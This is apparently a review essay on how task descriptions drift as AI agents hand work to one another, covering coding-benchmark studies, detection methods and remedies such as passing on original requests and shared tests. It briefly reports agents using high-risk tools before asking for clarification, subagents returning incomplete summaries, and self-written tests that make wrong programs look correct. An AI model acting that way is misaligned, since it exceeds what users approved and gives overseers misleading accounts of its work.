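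Typos can also break code even when the model understands the task. When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompts of a coding benchmark, scores fell sharply because models copied the broken names into their programs. One program had correct logic but could not run because it contained "numbe r" instead of "number". Language models rarely make such errors when they write handoffs, so the results for typos provide little evidence about handoffs.

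In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to make task descriptions ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The descriptions came from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. The share of correct programs fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

One original task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. These are the results after each kind of change:

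| Change | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Incomplete: leaves out "triangular" | A function that expects the area of the base as an input |
| Ambiguous: "three-sided form stretched across a distance" | A function for the area of a triangle |
| Contradictory: asks for both code output and a written formula | A function that returns both |

Larbi and colleagues count all three as failures, but the first program is a sensible answer to the new request. The volume of a prism is the area of its base times its length, and without the word "triangular" there is no reason to calculate the base from a triangle's measurements. The second is a misreading, because it ignores the stretching. A drop of 20 to 40 points therefore doesn't measure how often models misunderstand unclear requests.

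### Vague wording and missing conditions

A newer study separates the two kinds of change. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, made three versions of each description. One removed a single condition, such as "in ascending order" from a sorting task. Another used vaguer words, such as "arrange" for "sort", and the third had typos or broken formatting. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks that two of the ten models solved:

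| Model and benchmark | Condition removed | Vaguer words | Typos and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, HumanEval | −9.7 | −7.3 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, MBPP | −5.1 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, LiveCodeBench | −4.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | −9.7 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, MBPP | −8.9 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LiveCodeBench | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Removing a condition lowered scores the most in every row. For the other eight models, all open-weight, the drop on HumanEval was 7.9 to 15.3 points, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

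LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, was much less affected. Akli and colleagues say all scores on it changed by at most two points, but GPT-5-mini's fell by four. They attribute the smaller effect to the problem descriptions, which repeat the same information in several forms, including example inputs and outputs.

One of the problems shows how an example can replace a missing condition. It asks for n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k, with the smallest possible total. For n = 5 and k = 4, the answer is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18. The edited version leaves out "distinct positive". Taken literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers can make the total as small as you like. But the description still includes the example with its answer of 18. A careful reader can work out both missing words from that answer, because allowing zero would give 14 (0,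 1, 2, 5 and 6) and allowing repeats would give 5 (five 1s).

A small change in the average score can hide many changes in individual programs. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues counted the programs that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the edits. On HumanEval, about four programs were repaired for every ten that broke. On LiveCodeBench, the numbers of repairs and failures were almost equal, so the models were more sensitive to the edits than the change in their scores would suggest. The edits helped several models on 69 LiveCodeBench tasks.

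In one of these tasks, the model must find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network without loops. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between two cities. In the example, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The model instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, which is 4, and got 14. When the researchers removed the sentence that limited each road's length to 10⁹, the model used the right method. They guessed afterward that the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had led the model to recall a different solution.

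This deletion also differs from the one in the sorting task. "In ascending order" restricts the output, so removing it lets more programs count as correct. The limit on road lengths restricts the input, so removing it requires the program to handle more cases. A program that is correct without the limit is also correct with it, so an agent that drops a condition on the input may make the task harder, but its solution will still work for the user.

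Studies of paraphrasing depend on the rewordings keeping the original meaning. *SPARK* (2026) checked 500 programming tasks that a model had reworded with the aim of preserving their meaning. About 92% of the rewordings passed checks of both the edit and the meaning. One rewording turned a clear instruction into a list of questions, which left the next model to choose which details to implement.

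### Requests about whole repositories

Most tasks in those studies need only one short function. Agents more often work in a repository, which contains all the files that make up a piece of software. SWE-bench and its successors test this by giving an agent a repository and a description of a bug or a new feature. Tests that the agent can't see then check its changes.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote 381 of these tasks to resemble what developers type. Of 718 real requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. With realistic requests, the average solve rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points. Every model's solve rate fell more on bug fixes than on new features.

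The researchers varied the style and the information separately. Whether the wording was casual or formal made only a small difference, which depended on the model. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug had no measurable benefit.

A request such as "this crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves out what the program should do instead. It could return an empty result, use a default value or show a clear error message. An agent can find the crash by running the code, but it can't tell which of these the user wants unless something in the repository suggests it. Some of the lost points probably come from solutions that were correct for the shorter request but failed tests written for the longer one.

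### Benchmarks with faulty descriptions

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes the tests and every other solution fails. Audits in 2026 found that tasks often don't meet this definition.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them reliably. It found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these 138, so the figure is not a rate for the whole benchmark. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name. An agent can fix the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

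Another case closely resembles a bad handoff. A developer's change to a mathematical function fixed three separate problems. The benchmark's tests check all three, but its description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one and failed on the other two.

A model can sometimes fill such a gap from memory. In another task, the tests require an option called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training data that a later version of the software had added this option. A high score on a poorly described task may therefore reflect memory more than good judgement about what was missing.

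SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, though many of the repairs were to the grading software. The main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 tasks, and in another 15 it was a contradiction between the instruction and the tests. One task required agents to use a folder's name if no other name was available. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original developer had removed the ending, a step missing from the instruction.

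A second engineer who had not seen the original instruction checked the repaired one by solving the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks on the cleaned benchmark. So for the strongest agents, nearly all the remaining difficulty had come from faults in the tasks themselves.

Still, a description doesn't have to state everything. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes revealing only the names that the program defines and the tests use, or that the tests define and the program uses. The programmer can choose any others. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks when it received these names, an average of 1.2 per task. It solved between 70 and 73% when it received 5 to 17 names per task, but with one run per task, differences this small could be noise.

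### Whether precise tasks are more sensitive

The evidence is mixed on whether rewording does more harm in precise tasks, such as programming, than in open-ended ones, such as writing a report. In IntentFlux, the benchmark of revised conversations, code and arithmetic tasks showed the largest declines. But in the debates that Becker and colleagues studied, complex reasoning tasks drifted less often than generative ones.

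These results are hard to compare because each measured loss is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of rewordings that change the task, the chance that the agent's output then fails the original request, and the chance that the grading detects that failure.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of rewordings change a programming task, half of the resulting programs are wrong, and tests catch all of the wrong ones. The measured loss is 5%. Suppose that 20% of rewordings change a report task, half of the resulting reports are wrong, and graders notice 40% of the wrong ones. The measured loss is 4%, so the programming task looks more sensitive to rewording even though the report task drifts twice as often.

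None of these studies measures f for both kinds of task using the same rewording method, and f could plausibly differ in either direction. A programming task has more conditions that rewording could drop, but many of them are names and numbers that a capable model can copy exactly.

The evidence about c is better, and it doesn't support a simple rule. When Akli and colleagues removed a condition from nearly every HumanEval task, GPT-5-mini's score fell only from 96.3% to 86.6%. In most cases the model presumably guessed the condition, found it in an example, or faced tests that didn't check it. A missing "in ascending order" does little harm because most programmers would choose that order anyway. The missing field name in the contract-review task did much more harm because nobody could guess it.

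Missing information can be harmless in open-ended work too. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long office tasks and sorts the results by whether the agent still succeeds. In one case, it removed the words specifying which job a job description was for and classed the gap as benign. But if the agent had written about the wrong job, the whole document would have been useless. The harm depends on whether the agent can recover the missing information, which varies within both kinds of task.

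Open-ended tasks produce more varied output. In *Code Roulette*, repeated runs of the same prompt for the researchers' own open-ended programming tasks produced code with a similarity of only 0.7, which fell below 0.5 after they altered 10% of the prompt. For recent competition problems, similarity stayed above 0.5 until they altered half the prompt. However, many different programs can satisfy a request for a simple game, so a different program isn't necessarily worse.

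Programming tasks differ most clearly from report-writing tasks in how the results are checked. An exact test can fail a program over a single tie, while a report with one wrong assumption may still read well. But exact grading can miss errors. Dan and colleagues describe a task whose tests covered only the cases where something went wrong, so a function that always returned "false" would pass. Exact grading can also flag errors that aren't there, as with "get_annotation".

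Grading also affects the two seemingly conflicting results, because IntentFlux required perfect scores for captions and summaries, while the debate study counted even tiny declines in generative tasks as drift.

Drift is easier to see in precisely described tasks, and it does harm there when the lost detail has no obvious default. It is still unknown whether precise tasks drift more often than imprecise ones. Researchers could test this by passing both kinds of task through the same agents and having people judge whether each description still describes the original task before anyone grades the results.

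## How to detect that a description has changed

Whoever designs an automatic check for a chain of handoffs has to decide which versions of the task description to compare and how to tell whether they set the same task. A poor decision on either can let large changes go undetected.

### Comparing with the original

A system that compares each version of a description only with the previous one can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose each rewording moves the description by at most e, on some measure of distance, and the system raises an alarm when the two versions it compares are more than t apart. If e is below t, the alarm will never sound, but after n rewordings the description can be as far as ne from the original. With e = 0.04 and t = 0.05, twenty rewordings could move it by 0.8 without an alarm.

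If the system instead compares every version with the original, it flags the first version more than t away. The version before it was within t, so this one is at most t + e away, or 0.09 in the example. Comparing neighbouring versions is still useful afterwards, to find the step that caused the drift. In a conversation, the system has to compare against the original plus any changes the user has made since.

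*When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines* (Russell, 2026) gives some support for this. Russell grouped headlines and snippets about ten news events into 24-hour windows. Two people judged whether the reporting had shifted since the previous window, for example from an accident to an attack. Software turned each window's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and measured the distances between embeddings.

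AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen window with a shift has a larger distance than a randomly chosen window without one. It was 0.894 for distance from the first window and 0.797 for distance from the previous window, even though the coders were judging change since the previous window. But there were only 37 windows, and they seem to include the first window of each event, which is easy to classify because it has nothing earlier to differ from.

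The study used cosine distance, a common measure equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. This distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so several small steps can move a text farther than their sum. Five steps of 0.04 add up to 0.2, but they can take a text 0.85 from its starting point.

The two human coders did better than the language models. They scored 0.671 and 0.784 against the final labels on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best of six model set-ups, GPT-5.5 without the option to answer "uncertain", scored 0.549. It raised no false alarms but missed 8 of the 17 shifts. The comparison favours the coders, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between them. Their kappa with each other was only 0.570.

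These results only partly apply to tasks. When coverage shifts from an accident to an attack, a measure of topic can detect the change because much of the vocabulary changes too. But it may miss the removal of one small word that completely changes a task.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

A useful measure would give a small distance to a heavy rewording that preserves the task, and a large distance to a small edit that changes it. MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark from *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026), is a hard test of this. A language model rewrote thousands of olympiad problems into equivalent versions at three levels of disguise and into near-misses that change the problem, and two models checked the results.

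One original problem asks for all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, either d + 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime. Two of its rewrites are:

- **Equivalent but heavily disguised:** A theatre manager arranges n seats in a grid. For every row length d that divides n, d + 1 is either prime or another divisor of n.
- **Near-miss:** For every d whose square divides n + 1, either d − 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime.

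The near-miss is a different problem from the original, because 3 satisfies only the near-miss. It fails the original because 3 is a divisor of 3, but 3 + 1 = 4 is neither prime nor a divisor of 3. In the near-miss, d can only be 1 or 2, and both values work because 1 + 1 is prime and 2 − 1 divides 3.

Embedding models usually place near-misses closer to the original than they place true equivalents, because near-misses share most of its words and symbols. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model ranks the right equivalent first among 117,088 problems. On the hard tier, where the equivalents are most heavily disguised, no public model they tested succeeded in more than one or two of the 15,000 searches, a score of 0.01 out of 100.

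This score is harsher than it looks, because ranking one of the easier rewordings of a problem first also counts as a failure. A more direct measure compares the disguised equivalent only with the near-misses. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the equivalent ranked above all the near-misses in just 11 of 14,993 cases. In the other 14,982, any threshold loose enough to accept the equivalent would also have accepted a near-miss.

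Embeddings should do better on real handoffs, which rarely turn a number theory problem into a story about theatre seats. But outside this benchmark too, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* that embedding models group mathematical statements by their terminology rather than by the underlying mathematics.

### Training on near-misses

An obvious remedy is to train an embedding model on pairs like these. Habibullah and colleagues trained copies of a small model on two sets of 6,145 examples drawn from the same source problems. For one set, a language model followed the benchmark's own published instructions. For the other, a computer algebra program edited the equations and checked each edit. The researchers then tested the models on the benchmark and on real duplicates, which are olympiad problems that appeared in more than one official booklet. The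 table shows how often (%) each model ranked a right answer first:

| Training | Easy tier | Hard tier | Duplicates in another language | Duplicates in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 62.4 |
| Algebra-checked pairs | 17.1 | 0.2 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| Pairs written the benchmark's way | 62.4 | 9.4 | 66.3 | 46.3 |

Training on pairs like the benchmark's greatly improved the benchmark scores but made the model worse at finding real duplicates. Training only in English probably explains some of the loss across languages, but it can't explain the loss within one language.

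The likely reason is that in the hard-tier questions, the right answer is a thorough rewrite by a language model, while the near-misses are small edits. A model can improve by learning this pattern instead of what makes two problems equivalent. Even a simple classifier using only short sequences from the text distinguished the benchmark's right answers from its near-misses with an AUROC of 0.75.

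The training did help on 1,107 other problems with algebra-checked near-misses, where the model trained the benchmark's way ranked the true equivalent first 60% of the time, compared with 11% for the untrained model. But the model with the best hard-tier score, 27.0, ranked it first only 31% of the time. Across 22 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.06. Anyone who trains a drift detector on one model's rewordings should therefore test it on handoffs from another source.

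### Asking a language model to judge

A model can judge whether two descriptions set the same task. In the study by Habibullah and colleagues, one model judge kept 95.8% of the generated rewrites that were meant to be equivalent, and a second accepted 86% of those. These rates don't measure accuracy, because nobody had established the right answers. The judges disagreed on the remaining 14% of the rewrites the first had kept, so one of them must have been wrong in each of those cases.

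Most accuracy figures come from translations of mathematics into Lean rather than from handoffs. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, took 800 problems with correct translations and had a model make four small edits to each translation that changed its meaning. Every edited version was more than 95% similar to the correct one, character by character. Two judges then looked for the changes:

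| Judge | Near-misses wrongly accepted (%) | Correct versions wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Both must accept | 5.8 | 40.3 |

If the judges' mistakes were independent, both would accept only about 0.8% of the near-misses (0.083 × 0.095). The actual figure is seven times as high, so they mostly overlooked the same ones.

Strict judging also creates a lot of work. If 100 of 1,000 handoffs changed the task, the two judges together would catch 94 of them but also reject about 363 of the 900 good ones, so only about one in five rejections would be correct.

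Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones should do better, but the measured accuracy also depends on what counts as the same statement. *ReForm* (2025) introduced a set of 859 expert-labelled translations and reports that model judges had a 14% error rate on it. *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 300 of these translations by a stricter standard, which requires that a reader can see at a glance that the translation restates the text. Of the 150 that experts had labelled consistent, 56 failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 82% of the translations that were inconsistent by the experts' labels, but only 64% of those that were inconsistent by the stricter standard. However, the stricter standard tests more than whether the acceptance sets match, since 36 of the 56 were equivalent to the text but needed a longer argument to show it.

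Whether a model detects a change also depends on what it is asked. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100 when only one sentence differed. When a "not" was added to one sentence in texts of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 90 or more in 99% of cases. Such scores are reasonable for overall similarity, but a check that flagged only scores below 90 would miss nearly all of these changes. Swapping "and" and "or" lowered scores even less, although in a task description that swap can change whether one condition is enough or both must hold. It is better to ask whether any output would be correct under one description and wrong under the other.

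Models tend to give too many warnings when asked whether a single description is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that models reported ambiguity in programming requirements that were complex but clear, and that they often couldn't locate the ambiguity when there was one.

### Listing and matching conditions

A more careful method splits both descriptions into separate conditions and matches them. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, a model lists the objects, assumptions and claims in the source text, with a quotation for each, before it sees the Lean translation. A program extracts the same kinds of items from the translation. The model then pairs the items and grades each match, and the program gives the whole translation the lowest of these grades. If the source requires x > 0 and x < 1 but the translation has only x > 0, the program records the unmatched condition x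 < 1 as missing.

With the same underlying model, this method caught more inconsistent translations than a direct judge but raised more false alarms:

| Labels | Method | Inconsistent translations caught (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Direct judge | 82 | 8 |
| Experts' | Matching conditions | 87 | 39 |
| Stricter | Direct judge | 64 | 0 |
| Stricter | Matching conditions | 78 | 10 |

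*Mathesis* (2025) found a similar trade-off on school examination problems. A direct judge accepted every correct translation, but 27% of the translations it accepted were wrong. Checking condition by condition reduced that share to 6% but rejected 11% of the correct translations.

Making the lists can introduce errors. Aksoy and colleagues had a model break each text into facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, then had a program count the exact matches. Identical texts scored an average of only 58 out of 100, because the model described the same fact differently on different passes. A list can also include every item and still fail to preserve the task, as in the coin problem, where the first stage kept the numbers but not the relationship between them.

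### Proofs and counterexamples

When a description contains an equation, a computer algebra program can compare the original with the reworded version by looking for values that satisfy one but not the other. For example, x² + y² = 1 and x + y = 1 look alike, but x = 0.6 and y = 0.8 satisfy only the first, because they add up to 1.4.

Habibullah and colleagues used the program SymPy to build their algebra-checked pairs. They confirmed that rearranged equations were equivalent by evaluating both forms at more than 20 random points, and kept an altered equation as a near-miss only if a numerical counterexample proved it different from the original. A manual audit of 20 examples found no mistakes. But SymPy could read an equation or inequality in only about half of the 27,817 source problems, and the check doesn't cover the words around the equation.

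Searching for numerical counterexamples produces few false alarms but misses many defects. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) compared such a search with a model judge on three sets of Lean translations. The search raised 173 alarms, 4 of them false, while the judge raised 721, 185 of them false, so the judge found far more real defects. The search can also flag a faithful translation if the original statement was false, as happened with one textbook-style problem that contained an incorrect bound.

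To check whether two complete statements in a formal language mean the same thing, one can ask a prover to show that each implies the other. This test can accept statements with different meanings, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A prover can ignore the first statement, prove the second from scratch, and then do the same in reverse. A proof checker accepts these proofs because every step is valid. Under two of the four prompts tested, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs.

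One way to check that two statements are equivalent is to accept only restricted proofs of equivalence. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite with equations from the library, change variables or weaken a statement, and every part of it must use the other statement. None of the 104 non-equivalent pairs passed this audit, while 330 of 407 equivalent pairs did under the best prompt. The other 77 equivalent pairs failed, so a missing proof is not evidence of a change.

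*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the intended theorem into several consequences that are jointly equivalent to it. A translation passes if it implies each consequence and the consequences together imply the translation. The first check catches statements that are too weak, and the second catches ones that are too strong. Its verdicts matched experts' verdicts 98.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for an automatic attempt to prove equivalence to one reference version. Accepting everything that compiled matched the experts only 17.8% of the time, which suggests that most translations were wrong and that rejecting all of them would have scored at least 82%. The 98.8% is still a clear improvement on that.

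### Inputs that separate two readings

A single input can prove that two descriptions of a programming task differ if they require different outputs for it. The first test list in the subsequence example did not reveal a difference, but [1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7] does. Its longest strictly increasing subsequence has length 4 (for instance 1, 2, 3, 7), while its longest stretch that never goes down has length 2.

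This list has no repeated numbers, so it would not show whether ties count. Random tests can miss differences too. Of the 24 ways to order four different numbers, only three give different answers for the longest increasing subsequence and the longest increasing stretch: (1, 3, 2, 4), (1, 4, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1, 4). A test of five random orderings would miss the difference about half the time.

A system can search for inputs that reveal a changed description without knowing the right outputs. ClarifyGPT, which *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes, has a model write several programs from one requirement, runs them on generated inputs, and treats the requirement as ambiguous if their outputs disagree. To detect drift, one could write several programs from each description, the original and the new one. The best evidence of a change is an input on which programs from the same description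 agree but the two groups differ, since a single disagreement might just come from a bug.

The method fails when the programs happen to agree. If a model always takes "increasing" to mean "strictly increasing", comparing its programs will not reveal that the word "strictly" was dropped, although another model might read the new text differently. A disagreement also doesn't show which behaviour the user wants. If the original description doesn't settle that, someone has to ask the user. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) groups candidate programs by how they behave on the disputed inputs and lets the user choose between the groups.

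The same idea could work for tasks without code. For the vendor summary, a good test case is one where the deadline has arrived but the approval has not, because the handoff lets the agent send the summary then and the original description does not. The test should compare what each text permits, since a later permission check can block the summary and hide the error in the handoff.

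## How to keep the task the same across agents

The simplest way to stop a task from changing is to pass on the user's own words. This helped most of the models that Bu and colleagues tested on chains of maths problems. Other remedies include letting agents ask questions, turning the requirements into tests, and changing the agents themselves.

### Passing on the original text

An agent that takes over half-finished work needs the request, but it's less clear how much of the earlier agent's history it needs. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Handoff Tax* by switching models partway through the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used a cheaper and a stronger model from each of two families, Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol).

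The second model always received the original task description and the files as the first model had left them. The rest of the handoff took one of four forms:

- **Full history:** every message, command and result so far, with no sign that another model had produced them.
- **First model's summary:** an account that the first model wrote before stopping.
- **Second model's summary:** an account that the second model wrote after reading the full history, which it then no longer saw.
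- **No history:** only a note that another agent had worked on the task and that its changes were still in the files.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

| Handoff | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2 ($1.61) | 67.5 ($0.36) | 65.6 ($0.51) | 81.0 ($0.41) |
| First model's summary | 71.8 ($0.75) | 68.8 ($0.27) | 66.8 ($0.52) | 79.8 ($0.43) |
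| Second model's summary | 69.6 ($0.98) | 68.8 ($0.43) | 63.7 ($0.53) | 80.4 ($0.42) |
| No history | 72.4 ($0.81) | 79.7 ($0.50) | 60.9 ($0.59) | 75.4 ($0.43) |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 ($0.72) | 83.7 ($0.47) | 75.8 ($0.85) | 85.8 ($0.47) |
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7 ($0.40) | 58.7 ($0.06) | 54.6 ($0.41) | 63.6 ($0.05) |

The results cover only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch, which is why the single-model rows differ between directions.

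The best form of handoff depended on which model took over. The stronger models did best with no history, although for Claude the first model's summary was almost as good and slightly cheaper. The cheaper models did worst with no history. This is probably because a weaker model's history contains mistakes, while a stronger model's contains useful guidance.

The extra costs also had different causes. Each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary. Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps with no history as with Opus's summary, probably because it had to work things out again.

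None of these handoffs did as well as starting again. If the stronger model had discarded the files too, it would have solved 79.2% of tasks for $0.90 with Claude and 83.7% for $0.51 with GPT, including the money already spent on the cheaper model. The cheaper model's edits therefore seem to mislead the stronger one even without the history. Similarly, Menon and colleagues found that agents kept unsuitable stocks that another agent had bought.

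A weaker model's history isn't always harmful. With Luna's full history, Sol recovered 96% of the accuracy gap between the two models on 200 web research questions, compared with 36% on the coding tasks.

All four forms kept the original description word for word, so the experiment shows how much history to pass on but not how much harm rewording does. The original is also harder to identify when a user adds requirements over several messages. Ganz and colleagues tested 535 such conversations, again with full histories. When Claude's stronger model took over from the weaker one, it recovered 86% of the gap between them, compared with 31% in the other direction. The last requirement always arrived after the switch, so only the second model saw the whole task. In such cases, the handoff has to include every user message that still applies.

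Passing on the user's original request is harder when an orchestrator divides the work. An executor that receives a list of five books and an instruction to look up one of them may look up all five. Quoting only the relevant part can also fail, because a title such as *The Night We Met* is ambiguous without the rest of the list. A reasonable compromise is to attach the full request, mark which part the executor should do, and state that the user's words take priority if they conflict with the orchestrator's instructions. For very long requests, this brings back some of the overhead that delegation was meant to avoid.

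### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask about an unclear handoff before it starts work. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and can put a question to one of them. To learn which errors it should look for, they audited 824 execution logs from teams of agents and sorted the errors into four types. The last column comes from later tests of AgentAsk:

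| Error | What goes wrong | Share in the audit (%) | Settled by one question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message leaves out a condition, unit or boundary case | 29.1 | 82.5 |
| Referential drift | Agents use the same name or pronoun for different things, or different names for one thing | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| Signal corruption | An agent passes on a wrong result as fact | 36.8 | 75.4 |
| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent that is unsuited to it | 6.8 | 49.5 |

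Data gaps and referential drift, the error types closest to framing drift, together made up 56% of the errors. "Settled" means that AgentAsk didn't need to ask again, but the answer could still be wrong.

AgentAsk first learned to copy a stronger model's decisions about when to ask, whom to ask and what to say. Reinforcement learning then rewarded questions that needed no follow-up and penalized those that did. It also penalized frequent questions and rewarded correct final answers, so that AgentAsk would learn when not to ask.

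The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Average scores on five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, they rose by 4.40 to 4.69 points. In one system, on school maths problems, AgentAsk increased running time by 8% and cost by 4.9%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%.

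Better handoffs may not explain the whole gain, because a question can also make an agent recheck its own work. Since GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, its questions may also have contained hints.

A question helps only if it reaches someone who knows the answer. If the executor had asked whether *The Night We Met* was a book or a song, the orchestrator would probably have replied that it was a song, so the question would have had to go to the user.

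In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from asking the user questions. They took tasks that models could already solve and introduced one of four faults: an unclear or altered goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong value, or ambiguous wording. A simulated user knew the real intention and could answer the agent's questions.

In tasks that involved operating systems and databases, the faults lowered seven models' scores by an average of 41 to 50%, depending on the fault. Asking the user helped most with missing or wrong values, raising success by 12 to 23 percentage points for six of the models. With false assumptions, it raised success by 5 to 17 points. The paper gives conflicting scores for the seventh model, GPT-5.2. Success averaged 57% with an evasive user and about 67% with a precise one.

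In tasks that used outside services through an API, asking clarifying questions lowered scores, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Some agents stopped writing their tool calls in the required format once they began conversing. Others mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up. These scores look noisy, though, because three of the seven models did better on the ambiguous API requests than on the clear originals even without asking, so asking may do less harm than it appears to.

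Agents also often acted before asking for clarification. When a request contained a false assumption or a missing or wrong value, and the task included a high-risk tool, agents avoided using the tool before getting clarification only about 29% of the time.

It's hard to blame the agents for some of this. If the researchers replaced one plausible value with another, the request may have looked fine, so the agent had no reason to ask. Framing drift often has the same effect, because a slightly wrong description usually still reads like a reasonable task. An agent will notice missing details more easily than substituted ones, so it would be better to catch substitutions by comparing the handoff with the original and asking about any difference.

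### Written requirements and agreed tests

In some systems, the orchestrator must include specific information in every task description. Ding and colleagues required the reasons for the work, the background, the constraints and scope, the expected deliverables and the acceptance criteria. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has a similar list, and adds when to stop and report uncertainty.

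A list like this helps prevent omissions, but an agent can fill in every item and still get one wrong. Sun and colleagues could restore all four parts of a blocking condition correctly because they copied them from a reliable record.

It's unclear how much the list helps, because every multi-agent set-up in *MS-Eval* used it. Even with the list, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 tasks when delegating that it had solved alone. In 33 of them, the cause was a subagent's failure or unchecked output that spread to later work. For Claude Sonnet 5, this was the cause in 14 of 22 such cases.

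In one of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, a subagent spent only a few steps on the data and returned a summary that left out important details. The agents that produced the spreadsheet and the email relied on it. The main agent had been told to trust any output that satisfied its "return contract", the agreed terms for what a subagent sends back. Such a contract gives little protection if it specifies which fields a report must contain but not how to check what is in them.

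Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash a better plan for dividing the work didn't raise its success rate either. It closely followed the researchers' plan, which set out what each subagent should do and when, and solved about as many tasks as it did as a single agent. Its successful runs took about 13% fewer steps, counting parallel work once, but cost roughly three times as much.

Acceptance criteria are harder to misread when a computer can check them. Before the work is divided, someone can write tests from the original request and give every agent the same test files. Rewording the task description doesn't change the tests, and a program can confirm that nobody has edited them. For the teacher who wanted the three highest different scores, one test would check that 90, 85, 85 and 80 produce 90, 85 and 80. If an executor was told only to "return the top three scores" and its program returned 90, 85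 and 85, the program would fail that test.

A formal specification goes further and states what must be true for every input. For a list L of scores, the teacher's output R must meet four conditions:

- Every score in R also appears in L.
- Each score in R is strictly lower than the one before it.
- R contains three scores, or every different score in L if there are fewer than three.
- Every score in L that is missing from R is lower than every score in R.

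For each list, exactly one output satisfies these conditions. A program can check them on thousands of random lists without knowing the right answers in advance. The wording still matters, because changing "strictly lower" to "no higher" would allow 90, 85 and 85, and even 90, 90 and 85, although only one student scored 90. But in a formal language, that change is easy to detect because it's an edit to one symbol in a file that agents have no reason to rewrite.

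Tests don't catch framing drift if an agent writes them from a description that has already drifted. An executor that reads "return the top three scores" will probably write a test that expects 90, 85 and 85. Its own program will pass that test, but the program the teacher wanted will fail. Writing more tests from the same sentence only makes the wrong program look better supported. If the executor had first guessed the teacher's intention correctly, the test could lead it to change a correct program into a wrong one.

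Someone who has read the original request should therefore write the tests, and the user should confirm a few of the expected outputs. Users can do this even if they can't read code. A teacher, for example, can say whether 85 should appear twice in the output.

Even tests written from the original can have gaps, as in the subsequence example, and nobody can write an exact test for a request such as "a good summary". None of these experiments measured how much agreed tests help in a handoff.

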